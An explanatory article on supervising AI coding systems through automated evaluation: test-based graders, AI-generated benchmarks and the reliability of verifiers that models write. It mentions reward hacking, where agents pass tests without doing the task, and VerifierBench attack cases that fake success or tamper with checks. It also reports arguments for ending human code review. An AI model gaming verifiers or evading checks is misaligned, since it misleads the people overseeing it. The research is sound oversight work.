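# Automated evaluation as a way to supervise AI coding systems

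## What does it mean to supervise a coding system through automated evaluation?

AI coding systems are language models that write and change software, usually inside a harness, which is the surrounding program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its attempts. Such a system can read a large project, edit several files, run the result and try again, and a person may be involved only at the start and the end. Supervising it means finding out whether the work does what the person asked for, and acting on the answer. Traditionally, another programmer did this by reading the code. Automated evaluation replaces some or all of that reading with a procedure that grades the work by running tests or asking an AI model for a verdict, without a person judging each item.

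Scalable oversight is the wider problem of keeping human supervision effective when people can no longer check the work unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) gives the standard definition, which is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In 2016, Dario Amodei and others had defined it as the problem of getting the most out of a limited amount of human oversight when training a model. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) defines it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

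With AI-written code, volume seems to be straining human oversight before difficulty does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before the output is too hard for an expert to follow. They studied open-source AI projects on GitHub, the site where most such projects keep their code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half. Fewer comments do not prove less careful reading, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive.

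He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.) The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the pool of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also more often approved changes without commenting. Developers reverted changes at the same rate as before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The figures come from one unusually AI-friendly firm, so they can't be assumed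 to be typical.

Code is an attractive test case because people have little time for reading, and they can learn something about code by running it instead. They can't do this with a legal argument or a research plan. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from programming problems because these are hard for models to solve, but the solutions are easy to check with unit tests (small programs that call a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one). Code also suits methods that involve reading. An OpenAI team working on scalable oversight trained "critic" models to point out errors in model-written code. The team's paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reported that people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the bugs had occurred naturally.

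### What the verdict is for

The same test suite can serve three quite different purposes, and a fault in it does different damage in each.

Automated evaluation can be used to score a model. A benchmark runs a system on a fixed set of tasks and reports the percentage it solves. The verdict on any single task matters little. Grading mistakes on a few tasks shift the score, but a comparison between two systems can still be valid if the mistakes do not favour one of them.

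Automated evaluation can also check a single piece of work, such as whether a change should go into a product today. The individual verdict matters most here, because a good average doesn't help someone who ships a bug. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a code-review model that comments on every internal pull request at OpenAI. Everyday checking also lacks a benchmark's ready-made tests for the task. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests scale poorly outside the laboratory and may not suit the task or the user's expertise, which leaves users with the tedious work of checking the output manually.

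The last use of automated evaluation is to supply a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Test results and compiler messages can provide that reward, and *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that use them. A verifier is a program that takes one attempt and returns pass or fail. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that a bad verifier can repeatedly reward the same violation or reject valid solutions, and that the model learns from these errors.

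### How a SWE-bench-style grader works

SWE-bench is the template for much of this field. The scores in the original paper are out of date (the best model solved under 2% of the tasks), but the grading procedure is still used. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists benchmarks derived from SWE-bench that cover other programming languages, visual bugs and longer tasks.

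Each task has four parts. The *issue* is a user's bug report or feature request. The *repository* is the project's full code as it stood before anyone dealt with the issue. The *patch* is the set of edits the coding system submits. The *tests* are those the project's developers wrote or changed when they fixed the issue. Their fix is the reference solution, which the benchmark treats as correct.

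To sort the tests, Jimenez and colleagues ran them on the repository before and after applying the developers' fix. A *fail-to-pass* test failed before the fix and passed after it, so it helps show whether a patch solves the problem. A *pass-to-pass* test passed both times and is meant to catch patches that break something else. The researchers dropped tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. The pipeline reduced about 93,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks.

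Grading a new patch then takes these steps:

1. Reset the repository to its state before the fix and install the software it needs.
2. Add the developers' tests, which the coding system has not seen.
3. Apply the system's patch. If it will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the score is zero.
4. Run the tests and read off which ones passed.
5. Count the task as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passed. A missing result counts as a failure.

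A patch gets no partial credit, and it need not resemble the developers' fix. The median task has one fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the patch solves the task, and 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check whether it breaks anything else.

People did much of this work. Programmers wrote the issue, the fix and the tests for their own reasons, and the benchmark's makers set up the software environments by hand. Only running the tests and counting the results were automated.

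### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Take a toy repository with a function that should return the median of a list of numbers. At present it returns whatever sits in the middle of the list, without sorting. The issue reads: "`median([3, 1, 2])` returns 1. It should return the middle value in order of size, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has even length. An empty list should raise an error." A coding system hands in this:

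```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The hidden tests call the function on `[3, 1, 2]` and `[7, 1, 9, 4, 2]`, which the old code got wrong, and on `[5]` and `[1, 2, 3]`, which it got right. The new code returns 2, 4, 5 and 2, so all four tests pass and the grader marks the issue as solved. But for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` the function returns 3, and the correct answer is 2.5. None of the tests uses an even-length list, so the grader accepts a program that fails on them. This is a **false acceptance**, in which the verifier passes a wrong solution. Most papers call it a false positive.

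Now suppose a second system's code gets the arithmetic right for every list and, for an empty list, raises an error with the message "cannot take the median of an empty list". The developers' own fix raised an error that said "median of empty list", and one of their tests checks for that exact message. The second program meets every requirement in the issue, which didn't specify the wording, but it fails that one test and scores zero. When a verifier fails a correct solution like this, it is called a **false rejection**, or in most papers a false negative.

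Neither fault would show up while the benchmark was being built. The error-message test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix, as a fail-to-pass test should. The missing even-length test produces no result to inspect. The pipeline runs the tests on only two programs, the unrepaired repository and the developers' fix, and both faults concern other programs. Jimenez and colleagues did guard against a problem similar to the error-message one by excluding tasks whose tests call functions or classes introduced by the fix, because no outsider could guess the names. Other cases got through. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) names "overly specific unit tests" among the faults that led OpenAI to help produce a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified.

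Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. If *C* is the set of all correct programs and *A* is the set that the verifier accepts, false acceptances are the programs in *A* but not in *C*, and false rejections are those in *C* but not in *A*. When a program must pass every test, adding a test can shrink *A* but can't enlarge it, so it can't create a false acceptance or remove a false rejection. An even-length test would fix the first suite without adding false rejections, since every correct program passes it. A test on the wording of the error message would also shrink *A*, but it would reject some correct programs.

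False rejections and false acceptances also have different consequences. According to *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a false rejection denies a system credit it earned, whereas false acceptances can cap what resampling achieves. Resampling means generating many attempts and keeping one that passes. If wrong programs also pass, further attempts produce more of them along with correct ones, and the verifier can't tell them apart.

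### Why checking can be cheaper than producing, and when it is not

Supervising a coding system through automated evaluation relies on an old intuition that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the working premise both of training on verifiable rewards and of picking the best of many samples. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that, on most of the tasks, models needed fewer tool calls to check an answer than to find one by searching, and that the gap widened as the tasks got harder. In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models grade their own solutions step by step, and they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a model that had fewer than half of its steps right could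 get the same result by rejecting every step.

When there is exactly one right answer, checking is never harder than solving, because anyone who can produce the answer can compare a candidate with it. This method fails when there are many right answers, since a valid candidate may look nothing like the checker's own. An appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares the situation to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be hard to draw. Checking can still be easy when there are many right answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but dividing by two shows whether a given number is one of them.

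A programming problem has many correct solutions. Yin and colleagues point out that a solver needs to find only one of them, while a verifier has to accept them all and reject everything else. Tests avoid part of this difficulty by checking what a program does and ignoring how it is written. There are endless ways to write a correct median function, but all of them return 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. The difficulty remains wherever the specification leaves the behaviour open, as it did with the wording of the error.

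The effort of checking also depends on which part of it one means. Running a test suite takes almost no effort, but writing one means thinking of the even-length list unprompted. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* classes this as generation from scratch, with no presented answer to react to. Judging a single finished item can also take work. Trębacz recalled thinking that a model's review comment on her code was wrong, until an hour of digging showed her that it was right.

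### The proposal as four claims

Advocates differ on how much human review they would give up. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents already meet each goal of code review at least as well as people do, and that requiring human review throws away the gains from using them. Some have put this into practice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes agent instructions from the company StrongDM that prohibit humans from reviewing code. Others would keep human reviewers and use automated verdicts to direct their attention. Either way, supervising through automated evaluation requires four things to be true.

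1. **Machines can build evaluations that people could not afford to build.** This covers the problems, tests, verifiers and reviews as well as the running of them. For a sense of the prices involved, the agents in *SWE-Factory* (2025) turned 269 of 671 GitHub issues into working SWE-bench-style tasks, software environment included, at an average of $0.045 each.

2. **The verdicts match a careful expert's.** The expert here is someone who knows the project and has the time to look properly. That is a higher bar than agreement with a test suite, since project maintainers turn down some patches that pass every test.

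3. **The match survives when systems are optimised to pass.** A verdict may track quality well among programs whose authors were simply trying to solve the problem, and stop tracking it once training or repeated attempts select for whatever passes. The name for the failure is reward hacking, scoring well on the measure while failing to do what the measure was meant to capture. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, see an opening for it wherever agents write more than developers can review and the test suite is the only oversight left.

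4. **People can establish claims 2 and 3 without redoing the work.** A verifier could agree with experts on every program ever submitted, and nobody would be entitled to rely on it without some way of finding that out. If the only way is for an expert to read every program, the reading time that automated evaluation was supposed to save is gone. So there has to be some cheaper form of evidence, such as a sample that experts grade in full or a set of deliberately broken programs that the verifier ought to reject, and it has to carry over to the programs that no expert looks at.

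## Can AI systems create coding problems that are hard enough to test them?

A machine-graded coding problem needs a statement, a set of tests and usually a reference solution. A language model can write all three, but it seems unable to set a reliable test for a system more capable than itself. Suppose the grader fails any program whose output differs from that of the model's reference solution. If the model can solve its own problem, the problem is within the model's ability, and if it can't, the reference solution is wrong and the grader fails correct programs.

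This circularity objection matters for scalable oversight, where the system under test may be the most capable one available. But it assumes that the correct answer must come from the model's own attempt at the problem, and researchers have found several other sources.

### Letting the computer supply the answer

The simplest way for a model to create a coding problem it may not be able to solve is to write a program and ask what the program will print. An interpreter (the software that runs it) produces the answer, so the model doesn't need to know it.

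Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, turned this into a game between language models. It lasts 50 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. Each player writes a program as its question, along with nine different wrong answers. It gets three attempts to produce a question that meets the rules.
2. A sandbox, which is an isolated environment for running code, executes the program and records the correct answer. A program that crashes doesn't count.
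3. The game rejects a question that is too similar to one the same player has already asked.
4. All the players, including the author, answer the question in multiple-choice form, choosing between the correct answer and three of the nine wrong ones.

The models' choices depended heavily on which options they saw and in what order, so the researchers asked each model each question repeatedly, with new options each time, until the estimated share of correct answers had a standard error below 0.05. For a model that is right half the time, this takes about 100 repetitions, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05.

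The ranking comes from TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games that describes each player's skill by a mean and an uncertainty. Each player starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3. The system then compares players in pairs, and the one with the higher share of correct answers wins unless the gap is less than 0.05, which counts as a draw. A player's mean rises when it does better than its rating predicted, and the uncertainty falls when results match the predictions.

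In one experiment, four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5) played a game in which they set each other questions. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered those questions but set none. The weaker models' questions were enough to reveal a difference in performance between the two Sonnets, and the ranking hardly changed when the Sonnets later joined the game and set their own questions.

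There are good reasons to read these results cautiously. The models are all 2024-era except Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are trivial for a model that can run code, and coding agents do run code. Telling two models apart is also much less than supervising them, since a ranking doesn't show whether a particular change is safe to ship. The interpreter judged all the answers, so the weaker models never judged the stronger ones' work.

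### Starting from the solution

Execution can also supply answers for problems that require writing code, if the work happens in reverse order. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, a project at the Chinese technology company Tencent, produced 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages this way. Their process has four steps:

1. Take a piece of real code from GitHub and have a model, DeepSeek-V3, turn it into a self-contained program. The model makes trivial code harder and cuts down sprawling code.
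2. Have the model write test inputs for the program: a few basic ones to show in the problem statement, and at least seven for the hidden tests, including edge cases.
3. Run the program on those inputs in a sandbox. Whatever it outputs becomes the expected answer.
4. Give the model the program and the tests, and have it write a problem that the program solves. The statement must specify names and formats exactly and must not hint at the solution.

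If the starting program were the faulty median function from the previous section, which returns 3 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` instead of 2.5, the sandbox would record 3 as the expected answer. That answer is correct if the problem statement specifies "the upper of the two middle values", but if it specifies "the median", every correct solution will fail the hidden tests. Execution establishes only what a program does, so the tests are valid only if the statement describes that behaviour accurately and completely.

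Chou and colleagues used the full process for only six of the languages. For the other 14, where they had less code to start from, they translated leftover problems from the first six.

The same reverse order works with changes to real software, as in SWE-bench. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with Meta's private codebase. It uses the company's record of developers working with an AI coding assistant, and selects cases in which a developer typed a single request, the assistant changed the code, and the change was approved and merged into the shared codebase. The developer's exact words become the problem statement, and the merged change becomes the reference solution.

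To turn such a case into a task, the pipeline undoes the change in the current version of the code. It doesn't go back to the old version because some of the tools needed to build it expire within weeks or months. It then looks up existing tests that the change probably affects and keeps the fail-to-pass ones. The pipeline also applies several filters. In one, a model discards requests that tests can't assess, such as a request to explain some code. Another removes requests that mention the merged change by its number, because an agent could look it up. Tens of thousands of candidate changes yielded 132 tasks, which make up a benchmark called Harvest.

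An early version of the pipeline ran each test once on the code without the change and took any failure as a sign that the test was relevant. But on a system of Meta's size, tests also fail because a machine times out or runs out of memory. When those tests ran again during an evaluation, they passed even if the agent had done nothing. Jha and colleagues now have a model first check whether each test has any connection to the change, then run the remaining tests three times and count only the third result. This also increased the number of usable tasks from 108 to 132.

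Each answer in Harvest is a change that a developer requested and the company approved, but an AI assistant wrote at least some of it. If the assistant failed to make progress on a request, no change would be merged and the request would not become a task. The benchmark is therefore most likely to be missing requests that were too hard for the assistant.

### Checking a fast program against a slow one

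Programming contests suggest another source of answers. A contest program must produce the right output for every permitted input within a time limit, and the time limit is often what makes a problem hard. One such problem is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A brute-force program, which tries every possible start and end point, is easy to write correctly. But for a list of a million numbers it would have to try about 500 billion combinations, so a contestant needs a faster method. On a list of six numbers, the brute-force program finishes instantly, and its answers can be used to check the faster program's.

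*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model create new problems by adding, removing or changing conditions in existing ones from Codeforces, a popular contest site. The model then writes two solutions to each new problem, one fast and one brute-force. The system runs both on a large set of inputs and accepts the problem only if their outputs agree wherever the brute-force program finishes in time. This check raised the share of problems with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%.

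Checking a fast program against a brute-force one can miss some errors. The model may misread its own problem statement the same way when writing both programs, so that both give the same wrong answer. The fast program may also fail only on inputs too large for the brute-force program to handle.

The test inputs need as much care as the solutions, and AutoCode divides that work between three programs, all written by a model:

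- The *validator* decides whether an input obeys the rules in the statement. One contest problem asks for two perpendicular line segments of at least a given length inside a box. In a 4-by-4 box, a length of 5 is allowed, but a length of 6 is impossible, because the diagonal is only about 5.66. If the impossible case got into the tests, correct programs could fail on it.
- The *generator* produces the inputs. Some cover every small case, some are random or extreme, and some are there to make slow algorithms run out of time.
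- The *checker* decides whether an output is acceptable, including for problems with many right answers.

The model writes three candidate validators and 40 sample inputs, 10 legal and 30 narrowly illegal. The system keeps the validator that classifies the most samples correctly. It chooses a checker similarly. For interactive problems, in which the contestant's program exchanges messages with a judging program, the model makes slightly broken copies of the reference solution. The system keeps the judging program that accepts the original and rejects the most copies.

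Zhou and colleagues tested this method on problems written by people, for which official verdicts exist. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, tests built with GPT-5 matched the official verdict for 98.7% of submissions. On a larger set of 7,538 problems, tests built with an older model, o3, matched it for 91.1%, compared with 73% to 81% for earlier methods. The two sets contain different problems, and models wrote the submissions for the first while people wrote those for the second, so the gap between 98.7% and 91.1% can't be attributed to the better model alone. Because both figures come from tests for existing problems, they don't show whether the problems that a model invents are any good.

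### What people found when they checked

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to generating tasks. BenchMeUp, a system that builds benchmarks from a written description, needs about 36 minutes and $0.79 per instance. Checking whether the tasks are sound is harder, and people still had to do some of that work.

Chou and colleagues put their problems through three automatic filters before anyone looked at them. They first removed every problem that a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved ten times out of ten. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then checked for mismatches between the problem statement and the tests, such as different function names or a requirement missing from the statement. Finally, they sampled from different categories of problem to keep the set varied.

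The difficulty filter can keep problems whose tests are wrong, because correct solutions fail those tests and make the problems look hard. Scores that Chou and colleagues recorded at each stage, for five models on a sample of 3,600 problems, suggest that this happened. The difficulty filter lowered the models' scores by 18 to 23 percentage points, as intended. The critic then raised them by 5 to 7.5 points, as one would expect if it was removing problems that nobody could solve.

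Six annotators then checked problems in the six original languages and judged 87.6% of them valid. The check was fairly lenient. The annotators could see DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and verdict as they worked, and the same model had already approved these problems as the critic. They also assumed that the problem statement was correct and accepted tests that missed some boundary cases. The check did not cover the 14 translated languages.

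The most common fault was an incomplete problem statement. Some tests used a class name that the statement never gave, and others expected particular wording in an edge case, much like the error message in the median example. These faults may make the benchmark look harder than it is. In the six languages that people checked, about 33% of the problems were not solved by any model, and about 12% were invalid. If all the invalid problems were unsolved, they would make up more than a third of the unsolved problems. The rest would be valid problems that the models of mid-2025 could not solve. The best of those models, Claude Opus 4, solved 52.4% of the whole benchmark.

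For Harvest, two of the paper's authors checked the automatic filters by hand. They agreed with the model on whether a request was testable in 87 of 100 cases, and on whether a test was relevant to a change in 43 of 50. Before discussing the cases, the two agreed with each other 85% and 70% of the time, respectively, so a person would not obviously have done better than the model. The testability filter wrongly rejected 10 good tasks and let in 3 bad ones. Rejecting good tasks makes the benchmark smaller but not less reliable. Jha and colleagues nevertheless describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct change, because an agent could satisfy them with a narrow workaround.

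A group of elite competitive programmers judged AutoCode's problems and rated 3.2% of them as good enough for the top international student contests. Far more were good enough to train a model on, although the paper gives this share as 61.6% in one place and over 80% in another. About 23% involved something novel or creative. The experts found that the models mostly combined familiar algorithms or put a known trick in a familiar setting. The problems tended to test knowledge and laborious implementation, and seldom required a subtle observation.

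All eight expert problem-setters interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that they also often start from an existing problem. So borrowing is normal, but the models didn't add the new idea that a good setter does. They were also unable to recognise one. o3's ratings barely correlated with the experts' (0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty). The experts' quality ratings correlated with one another at 0.71, and o3's correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72. The two models evidently shared a standard that differed from the experts', so a second model's approval is poor evidence that a problem is good.

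Difficulty was a better guide to quality. The new problems were on average 334 points harder than the problems they were based on, on a scale where problems up to 2000 count as easy to medium and those from 3000 as very hard. The increase was 498 points for problems that experts called novel and 108 for the others. This increase had a correlation of up to 0.60 with the experts' quality ratings. When a model had to estimate the difficulty itself, the correlation dropped to about 0.18.

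A lack of originality may matter less in an evaluation than in a contest, since a dull problem can still show whether a program works. It becomes more serious if the models being tested have seen the same familiar pieces in training, because the problems may then all test the same few abilities.

### Can a problem be harder than the model that wrote it?

AutoCodeBench is good evidence that AI systems can create coding problems hard enough to test them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the problems and the solutions, yet it solves only 48.1% of the benchmark when given just the problem statements. Some of these failures are due to broken problems, but even if 12% of the whole benchmark is broken, as in the languages that people checked, about four in ten problems are sound ones that DeepSeek-V3 fails.

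AI systems can create coding problems that they find hard to solve, because creating a problem can be easier than solving it. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can be impractically slow. In reverse construction, the author picks a solution it can write, while the solver has to find one that fits the problem. The problems may not require deeper thought than the author is capable of, since some of the difficulty seems to come from combining requirements. All the models that Chou and colleagues tested did worse on problems that asked for several functions or classes at once.

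A model that sets problems for others may also favour related models. Chou and colleagues used only DeepSeek models to build the benchmark, and DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from the stage in which it served as critic. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nearly as much, and DeepSeek-V3 gained less than either, so the researchers concluded that any favouritism was slight. The pattern was clearer in SKATE, where most models did better on their own questions than on any other model's once the researchers kept only questions that the model that wrote them could answer.

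The circularity objection applies least to questions about a program's output. In the six-player version of SKATE, Claude Haiku 3.5 could not reliably answer any of the valid questions it wrote. The interpreter could still grade the other players' answers to those questions, because the correct answers came from running the programs and did not depend on Haiku's ability.

Brute force, at least as AutoCode uses it, only partly overcomes the difficulty of having a model create problems it can't solve itself. About 4.2% of the model's problems were solvable by people or by other models but not by the model that wrote them, and it took human experts to find these. One asks how many restaurants two rival chains can open in a town whose roads form a tree, given rules about which chains may be near each other. These are the problems one would want for testing a stronger system, but AutoCode discards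 them because the model's fast reference solution is wrong and disagrees with the brute-force solution.

A problem that has only a brute-force solution can be graded on small inputs, but the brute-force program can't show whether any program can meet the time limit on large ones. If every system failed, nobody could tell whether the problem was hard or impossible. A correct fast solution is difficult to do without because it shows that the time limit can be met.

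The remaining option is to set tasks that nobody has solved yet but whose solutions are easy to check. Gould and colleagues discuss this option but don't test it in their tournament. One of their examples is a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. They gave GPT-5 a simple theorem about divisibility, and Lean rejected its proof. The researchers say they are not Lean experts and could only suggest what had gone wrong. They could still tell that the proof had failed without understanding the error, which is close to the goal of scalable oversight.

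Their other example is a suite of unit tests that one model writes and another must write code to pass. Checking is quick here too, but a model can easily set a task with no solution, such as a false theorem or a suite in which two tests contradict each other. Gould and colleagues suggest that one could use only tasks for which the author can supply a valid solution, but this would bring back the circularity. They note that a tournament doesn't need this rule, because a task that everyone fails doesn't affect the ranking. Anyone who wants to know whether a system is good enough for a job does need it, because they have to know whether a failure is due to the system or the task.

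### Which method suits whole systems?

Most of these methods do not scale to real software, which is much larger than a contest problem. Predicting a program's output is not a useful test for agents that can run the program. Brute force can help with components that have a simple, slow equivalent. For example, a fast database search can be checked against a program that reads every record in turn. But an entire payroll system has no such equivalent. Tasks with easily checked solutions require a precise specification of what counts as a solution, which a theorem includes but a request for a better search page does not.

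Reverse construction from working software is the best fit. It needs no complete specification, because people have already used the software or approved the change. It also suits rewriting an existing system in another language, since one can run the old system to find out what the new one should do. However, the behavior found this way will include any unwanted bugs in the old system.

So far, though, the method has produced small tasks. The median change in Harvest is 39 lines long, affects two files and comes with a single fail-to-pass test. These tasks are still difficult enough to be useful. Five models from late 2025 and early 2026 solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them, with the best three within about one percentage point of each other. But the method can only produce tasks that a person or an earlier AI system has already completed. If an agent builds an entirely new system, there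 is no old version to run and no approved change to compare it with, so a person or an AI system has to work out the tests from the specification alone.

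## How reliable are the verifiers that AI systems write?

Writing a verifier from the task description alone may be harder for an AI system than writing a solution, because a solver needs only one correct program, while a verifier must accept every correct program and reject every incorrect one.

The risk of error also grows with the number of conditions a verifier checks, because a single condition that the task doesn't require can make it reject correct programs. If each of ten conditions independently had a 95% chance of being justified, the chance that all ten were justified would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

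### How to score a verifier

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether AI systems can write reliable verifiers. VerifierBench consists of 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks for AI agents. For each task, a model gets the instructions and environment a solver would get, and writes a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt. The model doesn't see a reference solution, but it can write its own attempts and try its draft verifier on them, which the researchers call self-testing.

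The researchers then freeze the verifier and run it on hidden cases, 4,993 across all the tasks. The 1,566 correct cases consist of the 222 reference solutions, 840 versions with cosmetic changes, and 504 that use a different implementation or reach the result by a different route. The 3,427 wrong cases include 2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work and near misses. The other 798 are attacks, which exploit a gap in the checks, fake a sign of success or interfere with the verification. An audit of the original benchmarks' own verifiers had already removed 45 flawed tasks.

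Only 47 of the tasks are code tasks, in which the verifier judges a patch for an issue from SWE-bench Verified. Another 95 are tool-call tasks, which depend on whether an agent called the right functions with the right arguments. The remaining 80 are state tasks, which mostly depend on the final state of the agent's environment, such as a bank's database.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the percentage of correct cases that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the percentage of wrong cases that it rejects, both averaged over tasks. The formula is:

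score = true positive rate + true negative rate − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100. One that accepts everything scores 0 (100 + 0 − 100), as does one that rejects everything. Random guessing also averages 0. A crash or timeout counts as a wrong answer, so a verifier that never returns a verdict scores −100.

### Too strict more often than too lenient

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in the same harness, Pi. Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest. The table shows four of the leading models, with scores for each type of task on the right.

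| Model | Correct work accepted (%) | Wrong work rejected (%) | Score | Tool-call score | State score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 | 83.0 | 29.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 34.6 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 | 72.8 | 16.5 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 | 85.2 | 16.1 | 50.1 |

Overall, every model's verifiers rejected wrong work more reliably than they accepted correct work. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct work and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong work. Crashes explain only part of this, because every model's verifiers explicitly rejected most of the correct work they failed to pass. On tool-call tasks, however, the verifiers from eight of the 19 models were better at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work.

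Scores varied widely with the harness, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, which was the best result overall. All four OpenAI models tested in Codex, OpenAI's harness, scored lower there, by 4.1 to 26.6 points. The harnesses came with different prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the harness software itself may not have caused these differences. The researchers also generated each verifier only once per configuration, so small gaps between models mean little.

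More reasoning did not help much either. In a separate set of runs, Yin and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra at low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, its overall score rose 0.5 points in Pi and fell 1.3 points in Claude Code. On tool-call tasks in Pi, the verifiers it wrote at high effort accepted 63 more correct cases, but they also accepted 128 wrong cases that the low-effort verifiers had rejected. They rejected only three wrong cases that the low-effort verifiers had accepted.

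### Verifiers that reject everything

False rejections are concentrated in verifiers that reject every case for their task, right or wrong. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, these all-reject verifiers produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. An acceptance rate of 67% therefore does not mean that each correct solution has a one-in-three chance of being rejected.

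In the low-effort Astra runs in Pi, the verifiers accepted all of the correct cases in 123 tasks, none in 76, and some in 23. Of the 222 verifiers, 75 rejected every case, whether correct or wrong. The published averages imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of correct cases and rejected about 92% of wrong ones. The 75 that rejected everything therefore lower the overall acceptance rate for correct cases and inflate the overall rejection rate for wrong ones.

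One correct solution is enough to expose a verifier that rejects everything. But a new and difficult task may have no known correct solution, so a broken verifier may make the task look hard.

The researchers read the code and generation records of selected verifiers to find out what had gone wrong. They traced the rejections by 16 of these verifiers, across 12 tasks, to conditions that the tasks did not impose. One shopping task required the verifier to recognise three office items in an order. The verifier's keyword list left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct cases.

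One coding task was to fix a fault in certain database queries in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. One of Astra's verifiers rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop patches from interfering with the tests. But Django also keeps ordinary source code in files with that name, and all four correct patches changed one of them, so the verifier rejected all four without running their code. Another Astra verifier for the same task protected the test files without this rule. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones.

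### Why self-tests miss the fault

The agent that wrote the faulty Django verifier had tested it. It wrote one patch it considered correct and others it considered wrong, and it fixed several technical problems until the verifier gave the expected verdicts. But the patch it considered correct changed `query.py`, so the test never checked the ban on `__init__.py`. The agent had made the same assumption about where a fix would go when it wrote the verifier and when it tested it.

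The tests lacked a correct patch that differed from the agent's own in a way the task allows. Eight of the 16 verifiers had this problem. More tests of the kind already used would not have helped, and neither would more wrong patches. A wrong patch that changes `__init__.py` should fail anyway, so its rejection doesn't show whether the ban is justified.

In the other eight, the agent never saw a correct attempt pass. One of these verifiers was for a banking task in which an agent could look up a customer's past disputes. The verifier omitted this harmless query from its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine correct cases. The agent that wrote the verifier also left the query out of its self-test. The test failed anyway because the agent had already used its 20 allowed runs of the environment. It submitted the verifier and acknowledged in its final message that the testing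 was incomplete. The other seven agents made similar admissions.

High reasoning effort made this shortage worse. Astra used up its allowance on 4 of the 127 state and code tasks at low effort in Pi and on 77 at high effort.

Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each condition to something in the task, testing it with permitted variations, and saving some runs for the final version. They did not test whether this works. They chose these 16 verifiers to explain failures, so the cases do not show how common each kind of mistake is.

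### Results on code

The best models do better on code than their overall scores suggest. On the 47 code tasks, the top three scores were 76.9 for Kimi K3, 75.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3's verifiers accepted 79.5% of the correct patches and GPT-6 Astra's accepted 78.3%, and both models' verifiers rejected 97.5% of the wrong ones.

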